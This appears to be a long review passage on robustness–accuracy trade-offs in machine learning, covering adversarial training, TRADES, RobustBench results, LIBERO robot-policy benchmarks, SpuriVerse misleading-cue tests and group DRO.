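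Nobody can try every allowed change, so researchers run the best attacks they have and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks run one after another, cut this to 18.5%, and more attempts with one of the four cut it to 7.4%. Croce and colleagues set up a public leaderboard that tests all models with AutoAttack and records any stronger attack.

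### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training changes what ordinary training minimises. Instead of the average loss on the training pictures, it minimises the average loss on the worst allowed version of each:

(1/n) · [max loss(h(x₁ + δ₁), y₁) + … + max loss(h(xₙ + δₙ), yₙ)]

Here δ₁ to δₙ are the changes to the pictures, and each maximum is over all changes within the limit. The algorithm alternates between searching for the change to each picture that most raises the current model's loss and adjusting the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping their original labels. Training takes longer because the search starts again after every adjustment.

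The altered pictures are extra examples with correct labels, so they could also improve accuracy on unaltered pictures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that they did when training data were scarce, especially for handwritten digits. With the full training sets, adversarial training lowered this accuracy, and allowing larger changes lowered it further.

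### Data for which no classifier can have both

Tsipras and colleagues also prove that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited training examples. This is an impossibility claim, and it holds for one stated distribution. The right answer y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees one strong feature and d weak ones:

strong feature: x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

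weak features: x₂, …, x_(d+1) = η·y + noise with variance 1

If p is 0.95, the strong feature is right 95% of the time. With η = 0.03, each weak feature alone points to the right answer only 51.2% of the time, but averaging 10,000 of them cancels most of the noise and gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. A model trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely mainly on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, cannot flip the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1. But the attacker can shift the mean of each weak feature from η·y to −η·y, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of an example with the opposite answer. Their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

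A classifier could resist attacks by following the strong feature whenever it disagrees with the weak ones. But they also disagree without an attack, in the 5% of examples where the strong feature is wrong, and the classifier can't distinguish the two cases. If it follows the strong feature in a share q of disagreements, it gets at least 5% × q of unattacked examples wrong and at most 95% × q of attacked examples right.

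| How often it follows the strong feature in a disagreement | Clean accuracy, at most | Robust accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 99% | 19% |
| 80% | 96% | 76% |
| Always | 95% | 95% |

In general, a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, this gives the 19% in the table. The theorem requires an ℓ∞ attacker who can change each feature by at least 2η. It also requires p to be below 1, because if the strong feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and lose no accuracy. Similarly, the conflict in the earlier regression nearly disappeared when the core feature was precise.

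One objection to the trade-off is that people recognise objects accurately and tiny changes don't fool them, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because models use brittle features that people ignore. Even if such a classifier exists, current models may depend on brittle features and would then lose accuracy if trained not to use them.

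### Choosing how much weight each goal gets

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of pictures that the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary, where its answer changes, that an attacker can push them across. If a face classifier gets 10 of 100 photographs wrong and an attacker can flip its answer on another 30, its robust error is the sum of the two errors, 40%.

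Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part. For a classifier that answers "face" when its score f(x) is positive, with y = 1 for a face and −1 otherwise, it minimises the average of

φ(f(x) · y) + max φ(f(x) · f(x′) / λ)

where φ is a loss that gets smaller as the number inside it grows, and x′ is any allowed alteration of x. The first term rewards the right answer on the original picture. The second rewards giving the same answer on the altered picture, and doesn't use the label at all. A smaller λ gives more weight to robustness.

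Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with inputs between 0 and 1, divided into stripes whose right answers alternate between "yes" and "no". Each stripe is as wide as the largest change the attacker can make. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can always push an input into the next stripe. A classifier that always answers "yes" has an error of 50% on both measures. The example is less convincing for photographs, because pushing an input into the next stripe changes its right answer, whereas a change too small to see does not alter what a photograph shows.

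TRADES did improve the trade-off in practice. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a network trained with the 2018 adversarial method has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. A network of the same design trained with TRADES has 84.92% and 53.08%, which is about two points less clean accuracy and nine points more robust accuracy.

### Is the cost a shortage of data?

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, trained CIFAR-10 models on training sets of different sizes. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew, which suggests that the loss might vanish with enough data. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the loss appear only as data increased. Both findings could be right if the loss first grows with more data and then shrinks. According to Raghunathan and colleagues,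 another team proved that this happens in a simple model when the attacker can make only small changes.

Raghunathan and colleagues use a linear model with more weights than the data can determine to show how extra examples with correct labels can make a model worse. Suppose the true weights on three features are (1, 0, 1), and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), whose right answer is 1. Many weights fit this example, and the training method picks the smallest ones, (0, 0, 1). Adding a second example, (1, 1, 0), whose right answer is also 1, changes the smallest weights that fit the data to (½, ½, 1).

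The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second is further away. Suppose the features are independent with mean zero, and in ordinary data the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. The average squared error then rises from 1 to 2.5. If the examples determined all three weights, the error would be zero. So the loss of accuracy comes from how the method chooses weights when the data don't determine them, and explaining it doesn't require a conflict between robustness and accuracy.

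Their remedy is robust self-training, which uses pictures without labels. A developer trains an ordinary model on the labelled pictures, lets it label a large unlabelled collection, and then trains a second model on both sets with a loss that covers original and attacked pictures. For linear regression without noise, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this never raises the error on unaltered inputs, provided the supply of unlabelled data is unlimited. On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled pictures:

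| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled pictures | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra pictures raised both clean and robust accuracy for both robust methods. They also helped ordinary training, so the fair comparison is between models that had the same pictures. Adversarial training had clean accuracy 7.9 points below ordinary training without the unlabelled pictures and 4.6 points below with them. For TRADES, the gap shrank from 11.2 points to 6.7. Half a million pictures therefore closed about two fifths of the gap, which supports the explanation but doesn't show that the rest would also disappear.

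A network can learn to resist some attacks without losing clean accuracy. When the attacker could rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width, an ordinary network had 94.6% clean accuracy and 0.2% robust accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised these to 95.0% and 73.9%, and adding unlabelled pictures raised them further to 95.8% and 75.1%. This result is more relevant than the one for pixel changes to someone worried about a crooked camera.

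### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that common image datasets don't force the choice that Tsipras and colleagues describe. They measured the distance between each training picture and the nearest one with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any single colour value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the closest such pair in CIFAR-10 is 0.212 apart, while the usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031. The smallest distance was about three times the size of the usual attack for photographs of house numbers, after the researchers removed three duplicate or very noisy examples, and 36 times for a subset of ImageNet.

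A classifier can have perfect clean and robust accuracy if every pair of pictures with different labels is more than twice the attack size apart. It gives each picture the label of the nearest class. An attacked CIFAR-10 picture would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any other, so the classifier would still label it correctly. Yang and colleagues point out that the distribution in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem lacks this separation, and conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

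The proof assumes the classifier has access to every picture that could belong to each class, not just a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, but expect close pairs to be too rare to matter.

The distance between photographs with different labels is weaker evidence than it seems that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, because examples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues are also far apart. In the case with 10,000 weak features, two examples with different labels will almost certainly differ by more than 3 on at least one feature, which is over 50 times the attack size of 0.06. Yet the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on that distribution. With thousands of noisy features, any two examples will differ widely on at least one. The measured distances are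 consistent with a good classifier for photographs, but people's ability to ignore small changes is better evidence that one exists.

Even if such a classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) has a "No Free Robustness" theorem about a family of distributions. For each distribution, there is a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and an algorithm can learn a simple classifier with 100% clean accuracy, but learning the robust one takes more data.

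The experiments by Yang and colleagues also point to a difficulty in learning. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached about 93% robust accuracy on the training pictures but only 43.5% on test pictures. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce memorising, helped on the house numbers. It raised one version of TRADES from 91.85% to 94.10% clean accuracy and from 54.37% to 62.41% robust accuracy. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.66% clean accuracy. On handwritten digits, robust training did not lower clean accuracy. The larger of two networks had 99.51% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 99.59% with TRADES, while its robust accuracy rose from 86.01% to 98.73%.

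### How large is the gap now?

In April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 included these models, all tested against changes of at most 8/255 per colour value:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Best entry from 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Several networks combined, 2024 | 95.23% | 68.06% |
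| Top entry, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top entry's clean accuracy is 1.1 points below that of the ordinary model. This gap understates the accuracy lost to robust training, because the top entry is a much larger network that also trained on 300 million synthetic pictures. Ordinary training with more pictures can exceed 94.78%, and it reached 96.4% in the experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues. The top entry still loses 20 points under attack. Accuracy is lower on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object and where the leading model on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

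The combined model, which joins a robust network to a second network, has higher clean and robust accuracy than the ordinary model, so the ordinary model is not on this leaderboard's Pareto frontier. There is still a trade-off between the last two rows, because the combined model has about 1.5 points more clean accuracy than the top entry but 5.7 points less robust accuracy.

Whether robustness is worth a point of clean accuracy depends on who might attack. Yang and colleagues note that most systems receive far more ordinary inputs than attacks, which may tempt designers to forgo robustness altogether. The leaderboard's attacks also require editing the image's pixels, which a person walking past a face detector usually can't do. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't guarantee a model is safe in real use.

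### Does resisting attacks help with natural changes?

A model that ignores tiny changes might also handle new cameras better. Croce and colleagues tested the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models on digitally damaged pictures, on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test and on pictures from another source. Models with higher robust accuracy generally did better on all three. However, they often had higher clean accuracy as well, so part of this may be because out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy tends to rise with ID accuracy. Many models trained against ℓ∞ attacks were also worse than an ordinary model at being less confident about pictures from an unfamiliar collection.

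Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features. Their explanation is that an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget has to divide it among the features that the model uses. Suppose a model gives a weight of 1 to a core feature. The attacker can spend the whole budget, ε, on that feature and shift the prediction by ε. If a spurious feature carries the same information in the training setting, the model can put a weight of ½ on each, and the largest possible shift becomes

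ε · √(½² + ½²) ≈ 0.71ε

Using the spurious feature has made the model more robust to attack but more fragile when the setting changes.

An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by ε at once. With a weight of ½ on each, the largest shift is ½ε + ½ε = ε, the same as if all the weight were on one feature, so the model gains nothing by spreading its weight. Spreading does help if the spurious feature takes larger values. If they are twice as large, for example, a weight of ¼ has the same effect as ½ did before, and the largest shift is ½ε + ¼ε = 0.75ε.

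Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with ordinary ones. Ten were trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks, with five attack sizes for each network. In one test, they replaced the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures, first with backgrounds from the same class and then with random ones, and measured the drop in accuracy between the two. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models had a larger drop than the ordinary network of the same design, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did. With the strongest ℓ2 training, ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

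The Waterbirds test measured the gap in accuracy between birds on their usual background and birds on the other one, after retraining only the last layer of each network. All ten models trained against ℓ2 attacks had a larger gap than ordinary networks, as did six of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. This is strong evidence that ℓ2 training widens the gap, but the ℓ∞ results are close to what chance would give.

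They also report that adversarially trained models keep a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and in varied rooms. The share stayed about the same on digitally damaged pictures, where the background still matches the object. This fits the explanation, but the share only roughly controls for lower clean accuracy, as the AlexNet and PNASNet results on ImageNet-V2 showed. The background tests are more direct because they change the suspected cue itself.

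Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that colour helped to predict the answer, then trained networks on them in the ordinary way. When the test pictures had the same tint, networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate under attack. A model can therefore score higher for adversarial robustness on data like its training data by using a cue that will fail elsewhere.

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) worked out when the effect reverses for linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature. They measured accuracy on a test set where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Whether the effect reversed depended on how closely the spurious feature tracked the label in training and on which feature separated the two classes more clearly.

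Training on attacked data lowered accuracy on the new test for both kinds of attack when the spurious feature was strongly correlated with the answer and clearer than the core feature. But ℓ∞ training raised accuracy when the correlation was only moderately strong, or when it was very strong but the core feature was clearer. This may help explain why ℓ∞ training increased reliance on backgrounds in only about half of the earlier models.

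To simplify the mathematics, Wang and colleagues attacked a trained classifier once and trained a second one on the altered data, instead of renewing the attack throughout training. Repeated attacks gave matching results in their experiments, but these used only artificial data with two features. Developers can't yet use the analysis to predict whether adversarial training will help or harm a particular detector in a new place, because how clearly a feature separates the classes is hard to measure in real photographs.

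## Do current vision-language, language and robot models fail in the same way?

Robot and vision-language models tested in 2025 and 2026 still depend on familiar conditions, despite broad pretraining. Robot models that complete over 90% of familiar tasks often fail when someone moves the objects or the camera. Models that answer questions about pictures do badly when a usually helpful cue points to the wrong answer. It is hard to tell whether this amounts to a trade-off, because most of the tests measure only how far a model's score falls.

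### Robots that follow written instructions

LIBERO, a benchmark from 2023, consists of simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to follow an instruction. Its usual test has 40 tasks in four groups:

- **LIBERO-Spatial:** pick up a black bowl from various places and put it on a plate.
- **LIBERO-Object:** put a named grocery item in a basket.
- **LIBERO-Goal:** carry out various actions with bowls, bottles, drawers and a stove.
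- **LIBERO-10:** complete longer jobs, such as putting two moka pots on the stove.

The model that controls the robot, called its policy, receives camera pictures and the instruction and outputs movements. A policy that combines vision, language and movement in one network is a vision-language-action model. A policy's success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task in time.

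Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks. Only the starting positions differ, usually by too little to see. The score is therefore in-distribution (ID) accuracy in a very narrow sense, and a policy can score well by repeating memorised movements. The effect is similar to that of contamination, where test examples slip into the training data by accident, although the near-repetition in LIBERO is part of its design.

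To test this, Zhou and colleagues changed the tasks in five ways. They altered the colour, texture or size of objects, moved objects elsewhere in the scene, reworded the instruction, replaced the surroundings, or asked for a different task, such as picking up the bowl instead of the bottle. These new tasks used only objects and actions from the training data. Each policy attempted each task 50 times. The averages below are calculated from the scores for all 40 tasks on the *LIBERO PRO Webpage*, because a few of the averages printed there don't match those scores.

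| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 92.2% | 96.6% |
| Object's appearance or size | 95.8% | 90.4% | 95.9% |
| Reworded instruction | 97.5% | 92.2% | 95.7% |
| Surroundings | 67.6% | 41.0% | 52.4% |
| Positions of objects | 0.0% | 0.5% | 20.9% |
| Different task | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

The "OpenVLA" here is probably OpenVLA-OFT, a version fine-tuned with a different method, because in a later benchmark OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% on the original tasks and plain OpenVLA scored only 64.6%.

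The high scores for reworded instructions don't show that the policies follow instructions, because a policy that ignored the instruction and repeated the old movements would still complete the task. All three policies failed when the instruction asked for something else, which the old movements could not achieve. Zhou and colleagues also replaced instructions with nonsense and removed the target object, and the robot moved in almost the same way as before.

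Moving the objects is a better test of robustness than changing the task, because the goal stays the same. A model that fails at a different task is failing to follow instructions, possibly because fine-tuning weakened that skill. When the objects are moved, the average for π0.5 combines almost all-or-nothing results, with success in at least 88% of attempts on seven tasks and none on 25.

### Which changes do the most harm?

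*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 policies on eight of the LIBERO tasks, with 22 changes made before the robot starts and 20 made while it is working. Average success fell from 89.5% to 57.4% under the first kind and to 62.9% under the second. The table shows some of the changes made before the start. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, while Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA also learn to predict how the scene will develop.

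| Change before the start | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 93.3% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| Reworded instruction | 94.6% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 97.1% |
| Texture of the work surface | 93.3% | 94.2% | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| Colour or surface of an object | 94.2% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 94.2% |
| Target object moved or turned | 36.3% | 73.3% | 64.2% | 60.4% |
| Obstacle that restricts the path | 12.1% | 17.5% | 14.2% | 88.8% |
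| Camera moved or turned | 15.4% | 0.0% | 38.3% | 6.3% |
| Delayed or altered timing of actions | 0.0% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 86.7% |

Changes in appearance did little harm, while changes in geometry or timing often did a great deal. π0.5 succeeded in 92.1% of attempts when the lighting or exposure changed temporarily, but never succeeded when the camera had a new position or angle from the start. This is probably because a policy has to use the picture to work out where to move. Dimmer light doesn't change which movement is right, but after the camera shifts, an object at the same point in the picture is somewhere else on the table, so the old movement misses it. This resembles concept shift, because much the same input now needs a different answer.

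Robot policies with similar scores on the original tasks can have quite different weaknesses. FastWAM scored 97.8% on those tasks, more than π0.5, but when the images had faults such as noise, blur or compression, it averaged about 10% while π0.5 scored 91.7%.

The results for moved objects also differ between the two benchmarks. π0.5 scored 20.9% in Zhou and colleagues' test and 73.3% in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. Zhou and colleagues defined new regions for all the movable objects and used all 40 tasks, while *LIBERO-Pro2.0* moved only the target and used eight tasks. These policies therefore don't always fail almost completely when objects move. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) also reports that minor changes can cause drastic drops in performance, but the size of the drop depends heavily on what moves and how far.

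The policies also do more than replay memorised movements. One experiment in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* froze the camera image for about an eighth of an otherwise unchanged run. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to between 32.5% and 55%, depending on when the freeze began. A policy that ignored the camera would have been unaffected. π0.5 usually lost less than ten percentage points, which could mean that it relies less on fresh images or that it copes better with old ones. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* is therefore more cautious than Zhou and colleagues, and says that unchanged movements do not by themselves establish memorisation.

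Some results for combined changes also need caution. π0.5 scored 70.0% with a tighter opening for the object and 92.5% with a new object colour, but only 12.5% with both. The other four policies in that test also fell to between 9% and 13%. The test had eight tasks, so a policy that always succeeded on one and never on the other seven would score 12.5%. The policies may all have the same weakness, but the combination might also have made most of the tasks impossible. The researchers describe six rounds of checks on the single changes but none on the combinations.

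### Do more specialised policies lose more?

The closest test compares separate versions of OpenVLA-OFT, each fine-tuned for one of the four groups of tasks, with a single version fine-tuned on all four.

| OpenVLA-OFT | Original tasks | Changes before the start | Changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate version for each group | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| One version for all four groups | 92.5% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

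The specialised versions lost more points because they started higher. They lost 38.2 against 33.2 for changes before the start, and 32.5 against 28.2 for changes during the task. Specialising added 4.6 points on the original tasks and made no measurable difference under changed conditions. It therefore involves a trade-off if robustness means a small drop, but not if it means out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The same issue affects *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark that measures changes relative to each policy's own score under normal conditions.

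Both forms are still specialized for LIBERO. A better test would run one policy before and after any fine-tuning on LIBERO, as Wortsman and colleagues did for CLIP on ImageNet. That is difficult if the untuned policy can't yet control LIBERO's simulated robot, because its success rate would already be too low to drop much, as with the broken face detector.

Policies with higher success on the original tasks generally did better under changes made before the task started. The correlation across all 17 policies is about 0.89, but it falls to about 0.64 without OpenVLA and π0, which both scored below 65% on the original tasks. The positive correlation matches the upward trend for image classifiers, although 17 policies on eight tasks are a small sample.

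The choice of inputs gives a clearer sign of a trade-off. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses a camera on the robot's wrist, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested a version without that camera.

| OpenVLA-OFT | Original tasks | Object blocking the view | Camera moved or turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| With wrist camera | 97.1% | 66.3% | 15.4% |
| Without wrist camera | 89.2% | 1.7% | 65.0% |

The extra camera seems to help in normal conditions and when something blocks the view, but to hurt when the cameras shift. Similarly, the second measurement in the earlier regression lowered the error until its relation to the answer changed. But the two versions were trained separately, so the camera may not account for the whole difference.

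Fine-tuning on changed conditions can improve a robot model's success under those conditions. The researchers trained π0.5 on 800 demonstrations with altered object positions, receiver positions, paths, cameras or robot states, mixed with 800 ordinary demonstrations. On tasks left out of this extra training, with the same five kinds of change, average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from tests with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With shifted cameras, it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. The comparison covers only changed conditions, so it can't show whether the policy became worse at the original tasks.

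### Pictures with a misleading cue

A person carrying an umbrella is usually a sign of rain, but people also carry umbrellas in the sun. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* presents a test, SpuriVerse, made of questions about pictures in which such a cue points to the wrong answer. Its creators found them by working backwards from a model's mistakes:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing collections and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
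2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 of these mistakes as probably due to a misleading cue, and human reviewers accepted 194.
3. For each of the 194, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The same answer was correct in all twenty.
4. They kept a question if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max scored at least 30 percentage points higher on the pictures without the cue. This left 124.

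Fifteen vision-language models were then tested on the 124 original pictures, the 1,240 generated pictures with the cue, and 1,240 ordinary questions from the same collections. Guessing would give an accuracy of 40.7%.

| Model | Real pictures, misleading cue | Generated pictures, misleading cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
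| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

GPT-4o's 15.3% is low partly because the questions came from its own mistakes. The other models, whose scores are more informative, all did worse than guessing on the real pictures, which suggests that the same cues mislead them too. Some of the questions may also just be hard, which is why the pairs of generated pictures matter.

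Even those pairs are not conclusive for every question. A model that is right 70% of the time with or without the cue would still show a gap of at least three pictures out of ten in the required direction about one time in nine, by chance. With three models to choose from, some of the 124 cues may have passed by luck. Luck can't easily explain gaps of 30 to 50 points between the generated pictures and ordinary questions, but it makes the exact number of cues less certain.

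Asking the models to watch for misleading features helped more than asking them to reason step by step. With this warning, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 16.1% to 41.9% on the real misleading pictures and fell only about two points on ordinary questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 51.6%, with no loss on ordinary questions. Both models were still far below their usual accuracy.

All 15 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these scores shouldn't be applied to newer ones.

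### When training against misleading cues lowers ordinary accuracy

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 11B Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of pictures. They split the questions so that no misleading cue in the test appeared in training, and averaged the results over five different splits.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama: misleading | Llama: ordinary | Qwen: misleading | Qwen: ordinary |
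|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Real misleading pictures | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated misleading pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The "misleading" columns give accuracy on real pictures. After training on generated misleading pictures, both models became much better at resisting cues they had not seen in training but much worse at ordinary questions. This is closer to a trade-off than anything in the main LIBERO results, where robots do worse when the camera is shifted but nobody has shown that they gain anything in exchange. Here a single change to each model raised one accuracy and lowered the other, as the intervention claim requires. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions lowered each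 model's accuracy on such questions by only about two points, so further training in general doesn't explain the loss.

The researchers attribute this to the models' dependence on such cues for much of their ordinary accuracy. That is plausible, since an umbrella usually does mean rain. But in every misleading training picture the most obvious answer is wrong, so a model may learn to reject obvious answers even when they are right. Training on generated pictures could also make a model worse at real photographs. Fine-tuning on the generated pictures without the cue would help separate these explanations, but the researchers did not include it in their comparison.

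The trade-off was also avoidable. With real misleading pictures, Qwen gained about ten points on new cues and lost nothing on ordinary questions. There were only a tenth as many of these pictures, which may be why both the gain and the loss were smaller. Llama lost seven points in the same experiment, so the result depends on the model. The test set had only about 25 real misleading pictures per split, so each one was worth four points.

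Whether the larger trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common misleading pictures are. Qwen gained 43.2 points on questions with misleading pictures and lost 14.0 on ordinary ones, so misleading pictures would have to appear in about 24% of all questions before the fine-tuned model gave more right answers overall. The figure for Llama is about 30%. The researchers found only 124 such cases among almost 56,000 questions, though their search could find only those that GPT-4o got wrong. A developer might still accept the loss if mistakes on misleading pictures were much more serious than mistakes on ordinary questions.

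### Language models tuned to one domain

The evidence covered so far is less direct for text-only models. Teney and colleagues tested models trained only to classify scientific abstracts, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared general language models with one another. Neither study tuned a current general model to one domain, such as medicine or law, and compared it with the original model inside and outside that domain. The results for images and robots can't fill this gap, because a new camera position has no close equivalent in text.

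Such a comparison would also have to distinguish losing an unrelated skill from becoming less robust to a distribution shift. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a general model to answer questions about one hospital's medical notes. If the model then gets worse at writing computer programs, it has lost an unrelated skill, which might not matter to the hospital. If it gets worse at answering the same questions about another hospital's notes, which use different abbreviations and layouts, it has become less robust to a distribution shift. That would matter to the first hospital as soon as it changed its record system.

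Contamination can distort both comparisons. If the general model's pretraining data included the test questions and their answers, its original score may partly reflect memory. Fine-tuning might then erase some of what it memorised, and the drop would look like a loss of skill. If the fine-tuning data contained the test questions, the tuned model would look better in its own domain than it is. The developer could avoid both problems by testing the two models on the same notes, written after both rounds of training.

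## Can training methods or broader data give both?

WiSE-FT raised CLIP's accuracy on both ImageNet and distribution-shifted images, so it moved the Pareto frontier outward. A method that only trades accuracy in one setting for accuracy in another moves a model along the frontier. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains for the group of examples with the highest loss, mostly makes such trades, though the gain in worst-group accuracy is often larger than the loss in average accuracy. Combining two different models or training on more varied images has more often raised accuracy in both settings.

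### Training for the worst group

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) lowers the average loss, so a small group of examples can have a high loss without affecting the total much. Group DRO instead minimises

the largest of: average loss on group 1, …, average loss on group m

This also protects against any new mixture of the same groups, because the average loss on a mixture can't exceed the loss on its worst group. The developer has to record the group of every training example, but the model doesn't need the group as an input when it is used.

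Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an efficient algorithm for this. It keeps a weight for each group, and the weights add up to 1. An update has three steps:

1. Multiply each group's weight by e^(step size × the group's loss).
2. Divide the weights by their sum.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the weighted loss.

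Suppose a detector has a single parameter θ, with a loss of θ² on daytime photographs and (θ − 1)² on night ones. If 95% of the training photographs are from daytime, ERM minimises 0.95θ² + 0.05(θ − 1)², which gives θ = 0.05. The daytime loss is then 0.0025 and the night loss about 0.90.

Now start group DRO from there, with both weights at ½, a step size of 1 for the weights and 0.1 for θ. The night weight becomes ½ · e^0.9025 ≈ 1.23 and the day weight ½ · e^0.0025 ≈ 0.50. Dividing by the sum gives 0.71 and 0.29. The slope of the weighted loss is

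0.29 · 2θ + 0.71 · 2(θ − 1) ≈ −1.32

so θ rises by 0.13, to 0.18. The night loss falls to 0.67 and the daytime loss rises to 0.03. Further updates bring θ to about ½, where both losses are 0.25. No value of θ between 0 and 1 could have lowered one loss without raising the other, so here group DRO only moves along the frontier.

### What group DRO achieved

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned networks on three tasks, each with a known spurious feature. In Waterbirds, the feature is the background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the feature is gender, since few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the feature is words such as "never", which usually appear with contradictions.

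At first, group DRO made no difference on CelebA, where both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, and little on MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, rare groups included. With almost no training loss left in any group, the algorithm had nothing to prioritise. (On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy did rise from 60.0% to 76.9%, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the results as showing no improvement.)

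To fix this, they stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by using much stronger weight decay or by ending training early. In the fairest comparison, they tuned each method separately and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. The table also includes upweighting, which draws training examples from every group equally often.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
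|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average (ID) | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Average (ID) | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Average (ID) | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
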